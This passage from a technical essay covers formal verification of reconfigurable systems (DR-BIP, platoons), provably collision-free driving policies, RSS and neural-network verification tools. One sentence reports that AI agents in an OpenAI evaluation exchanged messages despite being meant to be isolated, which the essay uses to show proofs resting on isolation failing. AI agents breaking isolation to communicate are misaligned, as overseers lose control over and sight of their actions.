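These invariants cover systems of every size but do not allow the size to change during a run. Sifakis and three colleagues extended BIP into the language DR-BIP (Dynamic Reconfigurable BIP) to describe systems that do change. *Programming Dynamic Reconfigurable Systems*, by El Ballouli, Bensalem and colleagues, defines it formally.

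A DR-BIP model consists of motifs, each of which is a group of components together with the rules that apply to them. Each motif has a map, which is a graph of positions, and a deployment, which assigns components to those positions. A position may be physical, such as a stretch of road, or purely logical, such as "third in line". Interaction rules refer to positions rather than to particular components. A ring, for example, needs only one rule, which allows each component to pass a token to the component at the next position. The rule applies to a new component as soon as it has a position.

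Reconfiguration rules create and delete components, add and remove positions, and move components between positions. Other rules act on several motifs at once, for example to merge two motifs or transfer a component between them. Sifakis illustrates transfers with a football team that has an attack motif and a defence motif. A player who drops back to defend starts coordinating with teammates by different rules.

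Interactions never alter the structure, and reconfigurations do not change the internal states of the remaining components. A DR-BIP model is therefore an ordinary BIP system between reconfigurations. In *DReAM* (2018), De Nicola, Maggi and Sifakis presented a related language in which designers can write coordination as a set of logical constraints. The three researchers acknowledged that it still needed evaluation on real applications such as autonomous transport.

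### A platoon that splits and merges

In *Four Exercises in Programming Dynamic Reconfigurable Systems*, El Ballouli, Bensalem and colleagues model self-driving cars on a single-lane road. Each platoon is a motif whose map is a line with the leader at the front. Any follower may request a split, after which the front part goes 2 per cent faster and the rear part 2 per cent slower. Two platoons may merge when the gap between the last car of one and the leader of the next is less than a distance *K*, and the merged platoon takes the front platoon's speed.

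Suppose five cars are travelling at 100 km/h and car 4 requests to split off. The two parts later merge while the gap is still below *K*.

| Change | Platoons, leader first | Speed in km/h | What must hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1-2-3-4-5 | 100 | Every car is in exactly one platoon, in road order |
| Car 4 splits off | 1-2-3 and 4-5 | 102 and 98 | The same, and each part has one leader |
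| The two merge | 1-2-3-4-5 | 102 | The same, and car 4 no longer leads |

The split preserves this structure. Cutting a line in front of car 4 gives two lines, and neither is empty because only a follower may ask to split.

The published merge rule checks the distance between the two cars but not which of them is in front. If each platoon has only one car, the rule allows them to merge in either order, so the car behind may become the leader. Anyone trying to prove that merging preserves road order would discover this and require the front platoon's last car to be the nearest car ahead of the other platoon's leader.

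The designer can require equal speeds within a platoon once the new leader has passed its speed to the other cars, but not after every step. Just after a merge, the cars still have their old speeds. The rules are also not enough to prevent collisions, because they allow a fast platoon to merge with the one ahead but do not force it to, so it could instead drive into the last car of that platoon.

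El Ballouli and colleagues simulated the platoons with between 200 and 600 cars for 3,000 random steps, which took up to five minutes, but did not prove any of these properties. In their paper on the formal definition, they describe how a proof could work. The designer first proves the motif correct for any size while its structure stays fixed, and then shows that each reconfiguration rule turns a configuration with the right structure into another with the right structure. By induction, the structure remains right after any sequence of changes.

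Preserving the structure is not always enough, as the group's own token ring shows. A component without a token may leave the ring as long as the ring has at least three members. Suppose that two of three members hold tokens and the third leaves. The remaining two still form a ring, but each holds a token and cannot receive another, so no token can move until a new component joins. A proof that rules this out must cover the components' states as well as their connections.

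### Removing a component without losing the token

Ahrens and colleagues developed a logic that describes connections and states together. In their model, tokens can keep moving between one reconfiguration command and the next. DR-BIP avoids this complication by removing a ring member in a single step, and most reconfiguration languages avoid it by stopping the rest of the system while they change its structure.

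Suppose that component *x* passes tokens to *y*, which passes them to *z*, and that *x* holds the only token in the ring. A program has to remove *y*. It could do so in this order:

1. Disconnect *y* from *z*.
2. Disconnect *x* from *y*.
3. Delete *y*.
4. Connect *x* to *z*.

Between the first two commands, *x* may pass its token to *y*. The program then deletes *y* along with the token, and the ring is stuck. Swapping the first two commands prevents this, because *y* has no token when its incoming connection disappears and can never receive one afterwards. The original order has the same kind of timing error as the two-step entry to the junction.

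The logic can be used to prove that the corrected program is safe for every ring that starts with at least one token and at least two members without one. If one empty member is removed, the ring still has a token and an empty member to receive it. The DR-BIP ring that jammed had no second empty member.

Such proofs use Hoare triples. The triple {*P*} *R* {*Q*} means that if *P* holds before program *R* runs, then *R* causes no error and *Q* holds when it finishes. The logic also has an operator that joins descriptions of two separate parts of a system, so the rule for deleting *y* can mention only *y*, and the proof does not have to describe the other components individually.

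But the other components are still running, so the proof's assumptions about them must stay true however they interact between commands. Ahrens and colleagues call such a condition havoc invariant. "The ring contains exactly one token" is havoc invariant because passing a token does not change the number of tokens, but "component *x* holds the token" is not, because *x* may pass it on. When a series of commands only removes parts, havoc invariance needs to be checked only once, at the beginning, and when it only adds parts, once at the end.

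People have to write the program, define the network's shape and state the conditions that hold between commands. Much of the rest can in principle be automated. *On an Invariance Problem for Parameterized Concurrent Systems* (2022) gives an algorithm for checking havoc invariance in a fragment of the logic that covers all the paper's examples. The algorithm's running time is doubly exponential, so it may grow roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where *n* is the size of the problem. This is already more than four billion for *n* = 5. *Decision Problems in a Logic for Reasoning about Reconfigurable Distributed Systems* (2022) studies the complexity of two other steps, checking whether any system fits a description and whether one description implies another.

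Ahrens and colleagues used their method to prove the correctness of networks that rearrange themselves as trees. Their model can represent delayed and lost messages, but it leaves out much of what data centres rely on. Its components have finitely many states, so they cannot store the identities of arbitrarily many others, as leader-election algorithms require. Each interaction also has a fixed number of participants, which excludes broadcasts to all components. As a result, the model cannot describe Paxos, a protocol for reaching agreement among computers.

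### Collective adaptive systems

Collective adaptive systems combine software, AI components and people, whose interactions can produce behaviour that is hard to predict. Fettke and Reisig (2026) argue in *Trust by design* that such systems need more than the established verification techniques. They prove a small property of each module and combine these properties, instead of searching for an invariant of the whole system. They also order two events only if one depends on the other, so unrelated events need no common timeline.

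Their example is a retailer's refund department. A customer makes a claim, and an authorised staff member accepts or rejects it. A colleague may take over the claim once, and nobody may decide their own claim. The model has six modules. In one, the department records each claim it receives. In another, a recorded claim gets a decider when a staff member is available. In a third, the decider approves or rejects the claim. Together, these properties imply that the department eventually decides every claim, whatever the sets of customers, articles and staff. This is a liveness property, which Sifakis's method of construction does not try to preserve.

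The final result omits one of the conditions it needs. The module that chooses a decider requires an available staff member who is authorised to handle the article and is not the claimant. No one can decide the claim if the only authorised person is the customer returning the article, or if the last authorised person leaves the company. Modular proof makes the omission easy to find, because the condition appears in the property of a single module, but the designer must include it in the final result.

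Fettke and Reisig describe their paper as a case study and leave the full theory for later. The people in their model vary, but its six modules and their connections are fixed. Their approach therefore has an advantage in proving progress, while DR-BIP and the logic of Ahrens and colleagues deal more directly with changing connections.

### Checking the model again after each change

A designer can also have a program update the model and verify the new configuration after each change, which avoids having to prove anything about all future arrangements. Each check covers one finite system, so the undecidability result does not apply. DR-BIP suits this approach because its models are ordinary BIP systems between changes. In *A Layered Implementation of DR-BIP Supporting Run-Time Monitoring and Analysis*, El-Hokayem, Bensalem and colleagues put reconfiguration in one software layer and the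 execution of a fixed configuration in another.

The check has to start from the components' current states. A ring of two works if it starts with one token, but not if both members hold one. The check must also finish before the system changes again. If a platoon changes every ten seconds and verification takes thirty, each result is out of date by the time it is ready.

A safer procedure is to verify the proposed configuration first and reject the change if the check fails. This works for a merge, since two platoons can stay apart, but not for a car breaking down, which no program can reject. A proof prepared in advance is more useful for such events, if the designer anticipated them.

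### Changes outside the rules

All these methods require knowing which changes are possible. A DR-BIP model has a fixed set of component types, and components can be created, moved or deleted only as its rules allow. El Ballouli and colleagues state that the language does not support "ad hoc dynamism". Verifying again after each change removes the need to predict the order of events, but the program must still detect each change and represent it in the model.

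Real systems may acquire connections that no rule describes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation that July had exchanged messages, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. A proof that relied on their isolation would not have applied. Designers can sometimes enforce such an assumption, for instance by making a platoon ignore radio messages from unknown vehicles, but they cannot stop a lorry from pulling in between cars 3 and 4. The map would then still show one car directly behind the other.

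## Proofs that driving policies are safe when everyone follows the rules

The platoon rules determine which car follows which, but whether two cars collide depends on their speeds and the distance between them. Sifakis and his Verimag colleague Marius Bozga have included both in a proof that no two vehicles collide if each keeps its speed low enough to stop within a stretch of road reserved for it. The proof covers any number of vehicles and does not depend on how a vehicle's software chooses its speed.

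*Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2022) assumes a central program that reserves the stretches of road. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2024), first titled *Safe by Design Autonomous Driving Systems*, removes the central program and lets each vehicle work out its own stretch from the traffic rules.

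### The map and the free space

The proofs represent the road network as a metric graph, a set of points joined by one-way stretches of road with known lengths. A vehicle's position is the stretch it is on and how far along that stretch it is. Distance is measured along the road in the direction of traffic, so two cars on opposite sides of a motorway may be ten metres apart in a straight line but several kilometres apart by road.

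In *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis allow a stretch of road to be modeled at three levels of detail, as a length, a curve that shows its shape, or a strip with a width. Once the map includes shapes, its parts must fit together. If one route between two points runs 100 m east and 50 m north, and another runs 50 m north and 90 m east, no flat map can contain both. Bozga and Sifakis complain that simulators built on game engines do not check for such errors when engineers assemble a map from parts. Lengths are mostly enough for the collision proofs.

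A vehicle's free space is the part of its planned route that it may use at a given moment. It starts at the vehicle and ends at a limit that depends on the traffic rules. The limit may be the car in front or a stop sign.

Bozga and Sifakis write each traffic rule in temporal logic as a condition that one vehicle's speed must meet at the next step whenever a certain situation arises. They then translate this condition on speed into a condition on free space. For example, the rule "be able to stop before reaching the car in front" becomes "the free space ends no further away than the car in front". This translation lets one proof cover many rules.

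### The braking function

The braking function B(*v*) is the distance a vehicle needs to stop from speed *v*. The 2024 proof requires only that B(0) = 0 and that B(*v*) always increases with *v*. If the brakes slow the vehicle at a constant rate *b*, then B(*v*) = *v*²/(2*b*).

With constant braking of 5 m/s², B(*v*) = *v*²/10. A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs 40 m to stop. If its free space is only 30 m, its speed must satisfy *v*²/10 ≤ 30, so it can travel at no more than √300, or about 17.3 m/s.

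The same function handles speed limits. Suppose a sign 40 m ahead lowers the limit to 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. The car needs 19.3 m to stop from that speed, so it can obey the sign if its current braking distance is at most 40 + 19.3 = 59.3 m. Its speed can therefore be at most 24.3 m/s, about 88 km/h. In the 2024 paper, speed limits shorten the free space in this way even on an empty road, so a vehicle that can stop within its free space is also within the speed limit.

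### Two contracts and an induction

In the 2022 version, time advances in short cycles. In each cycle the vehicles move, then the central program, which Bozga and Sifakis call the Runtime, updates the free spaces. The vehicles and the Runtime each have an assume-guarantee contract. Let *f* be a vehicle's free space and *v* its speed at the start of a cycle, *d* the distance it travels during the cycle, and *v*′ its speed at the end.

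| | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Each vehicle | It can stop within its free space: B(*v*) ≤ *f* | It moves forward and can still stop within the same space: *d* + B(*v*′) ≤ *f* |
| Runtime | Every vehicle has stayed in its free space, and the unused parts do not overlap | The new free spaces do not overlap, and each is at least as long as the unused part: *f*′ ≥ *f* − *d* |

The proof shows that two facts hold at the start of every cycle: each vehicle can stop within its free space, and no two free spaces overlap. It goes as follows:

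1. Suppose both facts hold at the start of a cycle.
2. The vehicles move. By their contract, B(*v*′) ≤ *f* − *d*, so each can stop within the unused part of its space. The unused parts do not overlap, because they lie inside spaces that did not overlap.
3. The Runtime assigns new free spaces that do not overlap. Each is at least *f* − *d* long, so every vehicle can stop within its new space, and both facts hold again.

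Therefore, if the facts hold at the beginning, they always hold. Each vehicle stays within its own free space, and these spaces never overlap, so no two vehicles collide. The argument applies to any number of vehicles.

Braking always satisfies the vehicle contract, which would be of little use if a vehicle could reach a position where no action satisfied it. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s has 60 m of free space, and in each one-second cycle it can brake at 5 m/s², hold its speed or accelerate at 2 m/s². If it accelerates, it will travel 21 m during the cycle and then need 48.4 m to stop, a total of 69.4 m, which is too much. If it holds its speed, it will travel 20 m and then need 40 m to stop, which is exactly the 60 m available.

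If the Runtime adds no space, the car starts the next cycle with 40 m and has to brake. It travels 17.5 m while slowing to 15 m/s and needs another 22.5 m to stop from that speed, so the total is again exactly the 40 m it has. Full braking can never violate the contract, because it uses only the braking distance that the car had already reserved.

The contract describes the vehicle only by its position, speed and free space. In principle, a neural network could choose the speed, as long as another mechanism ensured that the choice satisfied the contract.

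### Replacing the coordinator with traffic rules

Public roads have no Runtime, so in the 2024 version each vehicle computes its own free space. To ensure that these spaces do not overlap, Bozga and Sifakis use a principle they call rights-based responsibility. Traffic rules give each vehicle the right to a certain space, and the vehicle is responsible for driving safely in it and may rely on others to do the same in theirs.

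They also need two kinds of locality to keep the number of cases small. *Locality of context* means that a road network consists of a few recurring patterns, so a vehicle needs only one policy for each pattern. The three patterns are following a road, merging into traffic that has priority, and crossing a junction. Overtaking counts as two merges, one into the next lane and one back.

*Locality of knowledge* means that a vehicle bases its decisions on what is within its view. It needs to consider only the nearest vehicle ahead and the nearest one approaching on each road that joins or crosses its route. A proof about these few vehicles therefore also applies to all the traffic in a city.

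A vehicle may be just beyond the edge of the car's view, so the policy requires the car to drive as if there were one at the edge. On the road ahead, the car must always be able to stop before reaching this imagined vehicle. On a side road with priority, the car must assume that the imagined vehicle is approaching at the speed limit.

At a yield sign, the policy has two phases. The car first approaches in such a way that it can still stop at the sign. It enters the junction only when

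*V* · *T* + B(*V*) ≤ *D*,

where *V* is the speed limit on the priority road, *T* is the time the car needs to get through the junction, and *D* is the distance from the junction to the nearest approaching vehicle, real or imagined.

Suppose the speed limit is 50 km/h and the car needs 4 seconds to get through. An approaching vehicle could travel 55.6 m in that time and would need another 19.3 m to stop, so it must be at least 75 m away. If a hedge hides the road beyond 60 m, the condition fails even when the road is empty. The car has to wait until it can see further or get through faster, and it may wait indefinitely.

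To estimate *T*, the car simulates its own policy, assuming that the vehicle beyond the junction stands still. If that vehicle moves forward, *T* can only get shorter, so a decision to enter remains valid.

Other junctions have their own conditions:

- At a traffic light, the car may commit itself to crossing only on green. Even if the light turned yellow at that moment, the car would have to reach the junction before red and leave it before the cross traffic gets green.
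- At a junction where everyone must stop, the car waits until the junction is empty and it has been waiting longest. Bozga and Sifakis rule out exact ties, and suggest a fixed priority between entrances as a remedy.

According to the 2024 theorem, traffic that starts in a safe state stays safe if every vehicle follows the policy, so no vehicles collide and all obey the traffic rules in the model. The induction is similar to the one with a Runtime, but here the absence of overlap must follow from the rules.

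Two cars in the same lane cannot have overlapping free spaces, because the rear car's space ends at the front car. If a car at a yield sign has a free space that extends through the junction, it has met the entry condition. Any car on the priority road therefore has room to stop before the junction, and the priority car's free space ends there. At a traffic light, an overlap would require lights that are not red in both directions. At an all-way stop, it would require both cars to have waited longest.

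The last step is to show that these spaces never suddenly get shorter. A law-abiding vehicle never enters another's free space, and vehicles don't reverse, so the car or sign that ends a free space does not move closer. Every vehicle can then brake as planned, and the next state is also safe.

Some of the conditions are restrictive. One allows a vehicle no more than one junction or merging point in its forward view, although a driver on a straight city street can often see several. A designer could probably work around this by treating the second junction as the edge of the view. With junctions 50 m apart and the braking assumed here, vehicles could still travel at up to 80 km/h.

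A more serious gap concerns lane changes. Bozga and Sifakis's policy for them requires that no neighbouring car is changing lanes at the same time. But their formal version of the policy omits this requirement, and the proof lists safety conditions only for yield signs, traffic lights and all-way stops. The theorem therefore does not clearly cover overtaking.

The result also partly answers a question Sifakis left open in 2023, when he wrote that nobody knew how far designers could turn requirements for a whole system into requirements for individual agents. The theorem shows how to do this for avoiding collisions between cars that follow the rules, but not for keeping traffic flowing, since cars can all comply with their contracts and still block one another in a roundabout.

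### When the view gets shorter

A car's view often gets shorter as it drives, for example when it approaches a bend. The theorem allows this, as long as the furthest visible point does not move back towards the car.

Suppose a wall hides the road beyond a certain point. When that point is 40 m away, the car may travel at 20 m/s. After another 10 m, it has 30 m of visible road and must have slowed to about 17.3 m/s. Full braking at 5 m/s² over those 10 m reduces its speed to √(400 − 2 × 5 × 10) = √300 ≈ 17.3 m/s, exactly the required speed. The car can therefore reduce its braking distance as fast as the visible road shortens.

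A sudden loss of view is different because the car may have to brake beforehand. If a car travelling at 20 m/s enters a bank of fog and its visible free space drops at once from 40 m to 30 m, it still needs 40 m to stop and would hit an obstacle 30 m away at 10 m/s. To keep the guarantee, it must have slowed to 17.3 m/s or less just before the view drops, which means starting to brake at least 10 m, or about half a second, earlier.

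The autopilot can do that only if it can predict the drop. A map can show bends and hilltops in advance, but not a lorry that pulls up and blocks the view. The autopilot could instead use its memory of the road. If the 40 m were clear a moment ago, no vehicle that follows the rules can have entered them since, so the car could stop at the old limit. The published policy does not do this, because it computes the free space only from the current view. Even if it did, memory would not account for a child or a deer that had entered the road since.

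### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, an Israeli company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, had proposed a similar approach, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in 2017. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted to turn the ordinary idea of careful driving into formulas, so that a car that obeys them never causes an accident.

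The best-known formula gives the minimum distance between a car and the one in front:

*D*min = *v*r ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*r + *a*ρ)² / 2*b*min − *v*f² / 2*b*max,

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*r and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula allows the rear car a response time ρ, during which it may accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*min. The front car may brake at up to *b*max, and the last term is the distance it travels while doing so.

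RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance, and rules for priority and for areas the car cannot see. When the distance to another car becomes unsafe, RSS prescribes a "proper response", usually braking. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors also use induction to show that there would be no collisions if every car complied.

Bozga and Sifakis refer to RSS for their principle of responsibility, and both approaches derive collective safety from rules for individual vehicles. Bozga and Sifakis require the rear car to be able to stop before the front car's present position, as if that car might stop instantly, whereas RSS assumes the front car needs some distance to stop. The table compares the two approaches for a response time of half a second, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking rates of 5 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car.

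| Situation | Bozga and Sifakis | RSS |
|---|---|---|
| Both cars at 20 m/s | 40 m | 29 m |
| Both cars at 30 m/s | 90 m | 55 m |
| Rear car at 20 m/s, front car stationary | 40 m | 54 m |

The last row reverses the pattern because the RSS distance includes the distance travelled during the response time, while the 40 m is counted only from when the brakes are working. RSS lets many more cars use a motorway. But if the front car hits a stationary lorry, it may stop in much less than its braking distance, and a car following at the RSS distance may be unable to stop in time.

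RSS also depends heavily on its input values, and the formula does not determine how pessimistic they should be. Assuming that the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 increases the safe distance at 20 m/s from 29 m to 34 m.

Engineers have since used RSS in software and in standards work. Intel, which bought Mobileye in 2017, released an open-source library that implements RSS, and the driving simulator CARLA supports that library. In 2022 the IEEE, an engineering association, issued standard 2846, which specifies the kinds of assumptions that safety models must make about other road users, such as how hard a car in front may brake, but does not set their values.

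In the same year, Ichiro Hasuo and colleagues published an extension called goal-aware RSS. The original rules can keep a car safe without helping it reach its goal. The extension also covers goals, such as stopping at a given place on the hard shoulder, and builds the proof for a whole manoeuvre from proofs for its parts. This brings it closer to Bozga and Sifakis's work, which also gives the car a complete policy for when to wait and when to go.

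### Speeding drivers, wrong perceptions and wet roads

An obvious objection to these theorems is that people break traffic rules. At the yield sign, the car entered because the nearest vehicle was 75 m away and could travel only 55.6 m in 4 seconds at the permitted 13.9 m/s. At 20 m/s, that vehicle would cover 80 m and reach the junction while the car was still in it.

Designers can protect the car by assuming that other vehicles drive faster than the law allows. If they assume 20 m/s, the required distance rises from 75 m to 120 m, so the car will wait longer and miss many safe opportunities. They can make this trade for speeding but hardly for every violation, because a car that allowed for drivers ignoring red lights could almost never cross on green.

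When other vehicles break the rules, the theorem about traffic as a whole no longer applies. A car that can stop within its free space still will not run into a vehicle that was already ahead of it, even if that vehicle stops instantly, but it may be hit from behind or from the side. The theorem never covered pedestrians or cyclists, because the only obstacles in the model are vehicles and signals.

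Perception is a harder problem for the proof. Bozga and Sifakis assume that a separate module supplies a correct map of the surroundings. Other guarantees depend on the same condition. *Argus* (2025), for example, describes a system that takes control from a learned autopilot when it detects a hazard. The paper guarantees detection of all listed hazards only "given accurate perception and dynamics".

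If engineers know how large an error can be, they can subtract it from the free space. A car that may misjudge distances by up to 3 m should treat 40 m as 37 m and travel at no more than 19.2 m/s. This margin does not help when the perception module fails to detect a stationary lorry. The imagined vehicle does not help either, because it represents what is beyond the sensors' view and the lorry is within view. Engineers can still use the proof to identify which facts matter most, such as the position of the nearest obstacle and how far the road is really visible.

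Braking also varies with the tyres, load and road surface. Li and colleagues note that measuring a vehicle's dynamic characteristics can take considerable experimental work. If a wet road reduces braking from 5 to 3 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 67 m to stop instead of 40 m. After 40 m it is still travelling at 12.6 m/s.

A designer can use a pessimistic braking function instead of an exact one, and the guarantee holds as long as the real car always stops within the predicted distance. With 40 m of free space and an assumed deceleration of 3 m/s², the car may travel at only 15.5 m/s. The car must slow down before it reaches a patch of ice, just as it must before a bank of fog. The entry condition at a yield sign also uses the other vehicle's braking distance, which the car can only guess, and a loaded lorry may need much more room to stop than a small car.

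### From a policy to an autopilot

Even if all these assumptions were true, the theorem would apply only to the policy as described on paper. In 2022 Bozga and Sifakis were developing a simulator for their method and showed examples with 5 and 18 vehicles. In 2024 their list of future work still included implementing the uncoordinated version, validating it in simulation, and adding U-turns, parking and a two-dimensional road.

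*Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and Gerasimou, 2025) presents a framework that checks a controller's code before it runs, instead of checking a model of the controller. Such a method could show that a program follows a proven policy, but not that the program receives correct information.

The difference between policy and autopilot also explains how Sifakis can prove driving policies safe and yet, with Li and colleagues, call it "virtually impossible" to validate driving systems with verification. That judgement is about existing autopilots, which engineers would have to model after building them, including their neural networks. The theorem instead starts with a policy simple enough to prove safe, and the proof does not cover perception.

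In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel recommend this kind of division, which combines model-based design with machine learning. In a self-driving car, neural networks could interpret the camera images while a proven policy chose the speed.

For autopilots designed in another way, the theorem is useful mainly as a standard to test against. Researchers derive simulation tests from the same constraints, and an autopilot that fails one is not following a safe policy. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) requires a cautious autopilot to keep its braking distance within the distance available. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) applies the idea of locality to autopilots that have no separate policy to verify.

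A manufacturer that used the proven policy would still have to test its car's cameras, brakes and code, but it would not have to test the policy in every combination of vehicles that follow the rules, because the proof by induction already covers them.

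## Proofs about components that learn

The proven driving policy leaves perception to neural networks, and some designers also let a network choose the speed or the steering. Sifakis doubts that either kind of network can be verified by proof. In 2023 he judged that testing was the only practical way to examine a neural network. In 2026 he called AI systems "opaque, empirical, and unpredictable", and wrote that AI components currently cannot achieve the failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour that safety-critical tasks require.

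Yet researchers have been proving properties of trained networks for about a decade. Their results contradict Sifakis's judgement for small networks whose inputs are quantities such as speed and distance, but he is still mostly right about networks that interpret camera images.

### Bounds and cases

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, often with a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The usual function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Training determines the weights, and a program can read them and calculate with them even if nobody understands why they have those values.

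To verify a network, an engineer states an input region and an output property. The tool must then show that every input in the region gives an output with the property, or find one that doesn't. Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and the output

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁).

The property is that *y* is never more than 1.5. The region contains infinitely many inputs, so no number of tests can prove this.

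Bound propagation computes the range of possible values at each layer of the network from the ranges at the layer before. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The same holds for the second, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both units to output 1 at once, which would require each input to be larger than the other.

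Case splitting removes the contradiction. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the second unit outputs 0 and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₂ is larger, the first unit outputs 0 and *y* is again at most 1. The two cases cover the whole region, so the property holds.

A better kind of bound avoids the split in this example. For *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never exceeds the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. Adding the lines for the two units gives

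*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel because the lines, unlike the ranges, preserve the connection between the two units. But the lines are still loose, since the bound remains 1 even when *x*₁ = *x*₂ and the true output is 0. These errors build up in a deep network, so the leading tools compute linear bounds first and split cases only where the bounds fail.

Splitting can require a great deal of computation because each ReLU is either active or inactive, so *n* of them give up to 2ⁿ cases. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all instances quickly.

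### Reluplex and collision avoidance

In 2017 dedicated tools could verify networks with about 10 to 20 hidden units. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) extended this to networks with 300 ReLUs, for which a full list of cases would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries. They tested the method on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks take the speeds and courses of two aircraft as input and output either advice to turn or an all-clear.

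Reluplex searches for a counterexample. In the small network above, it would look for inputs between 0 and 1 that make *y* greater than 1.5. If it shows that there are none, the property holds. It starts from the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities, and at first allows a ReLU's output not to match its input. It then repairs these mismatches one at a time and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary, so many units are never split.

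Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does when that aircraft is close and on a collision course. Engineers could write these properties down because the inputs are physical quantities.

ACAS Xu has since become a routine test. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

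### What the 2026 tools can prove

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the main track had 8 teams and 16 sets of problems. In 2026 it had 11 teams and 24 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks ranged in size from about 100 parameters (the numbers fixed by training) to 138 million.

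| Problem set | Parameters | Average time limit | Most problems settled by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | 600 s | 68 of 69 |
| Recognising objects after a tiny camera movement | 466,000–7.4 million | 209 s | 99 of 100 |
| Classifying images into 100 kinds | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Hard problems from robustly trained image classifiers | not listed | 360 s | 38 of 60 |

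The 94 per cent does not describe neural networks in general. Entrants propose problem sets and vote on which belong in the main track. The proposers of the 100-kinds set first removed every problem that a simple method could solve. Some networks are simplified to make them verifiable. For instance, the vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters and classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

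Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, NeuralSAT gave 94, and an early prototype gave 955. There may be more errors, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Rounding is another difficulty, since many tools assume exact arithmetic while real networks round their numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

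Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant, which shows how much less labour such tools now take to build. It settled 3,108 problems with no recorded error.

### Controllers in a closed loop

A proof about a network alone does not establish that the machine it controls is safe, because each output changes the next input. To verify the network and machine together, a tool starts with a region of possible states, bounds the commands the network could give in that region, and calculates every state the machine could reach by the next command. It repeats these steps until it reaches the time limit in the property. The bounds are slightly too wide at each step, and the excess can grow until they are too wide to prove the property.

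Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four tools on 12 such systems. In one, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's acceleration. The car starts at about 30 m/s, 79 to 100 m behind another car, which suddenly brakes. The tools had to prove that for five seconds the gap stays above 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. All four did, the slowest in just over three seconds. But the proof covers only one manoeuvre by one car ahead, while Bozga and Sifakis's theorem covers any amount of traffic that follows the rules.

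A system related to ACAS Xu shows why the loop between network, pilot and aircraft matters. One aircraft is about 130 feet above another and descending towards it. The network advises the pilot, who can comply by choosing any of several accelerations, and the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. With an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, two tools proved that they do, even if the pilot always makes the worst permitted choice. At 22.5 feet per second, the aircraft stay far enough apart if the pilot always chooses the middle option, but not if the pilot always chooses the worst.

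At 28.5 feet per second the tools found violations either way, but no advice from the network could have prevented them. Even if the pilot immediately pulled up at a third of g, the strongest acceleration in the model, a gap of 133 feet would shrink to 110 feet after one second and 97 after two. The engineers would therefore have to change the starting conditions or the requirement.

The networks in this competition remain small, with at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, one tool finished in 33 seconds, while another split the starting region into 1,024 boxes and needed almost an hour. A third succeeded only after making that region a hundred times narrower in each direction. No tool could prove that a docking spacecraft obeys its speed limit for 40 seconds, although simulations suggested that it does. Sasaki and colleagues used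 the same systems as in 2025 and report essentially the same results, with some faster running times.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can prove safety without a time limit. It is a function of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state and, once it is zero or more, never becomes negative again. The previous section contained one. If a car has free space *f* and speed *v*, and brakes at 5 m/s², let

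*h* = *f* − *v*²/10.

This is the distance left over after a full stop, and the vehicle contract keeps it at zero or more.

A neural controller can break this condition. In the earlier example of a car with 60 m of free space, accelerating for one second would lower *h* from 20 m to −9.4 m. A verifier must show that the network never breaks the condition in any state where *h* is zero or more.

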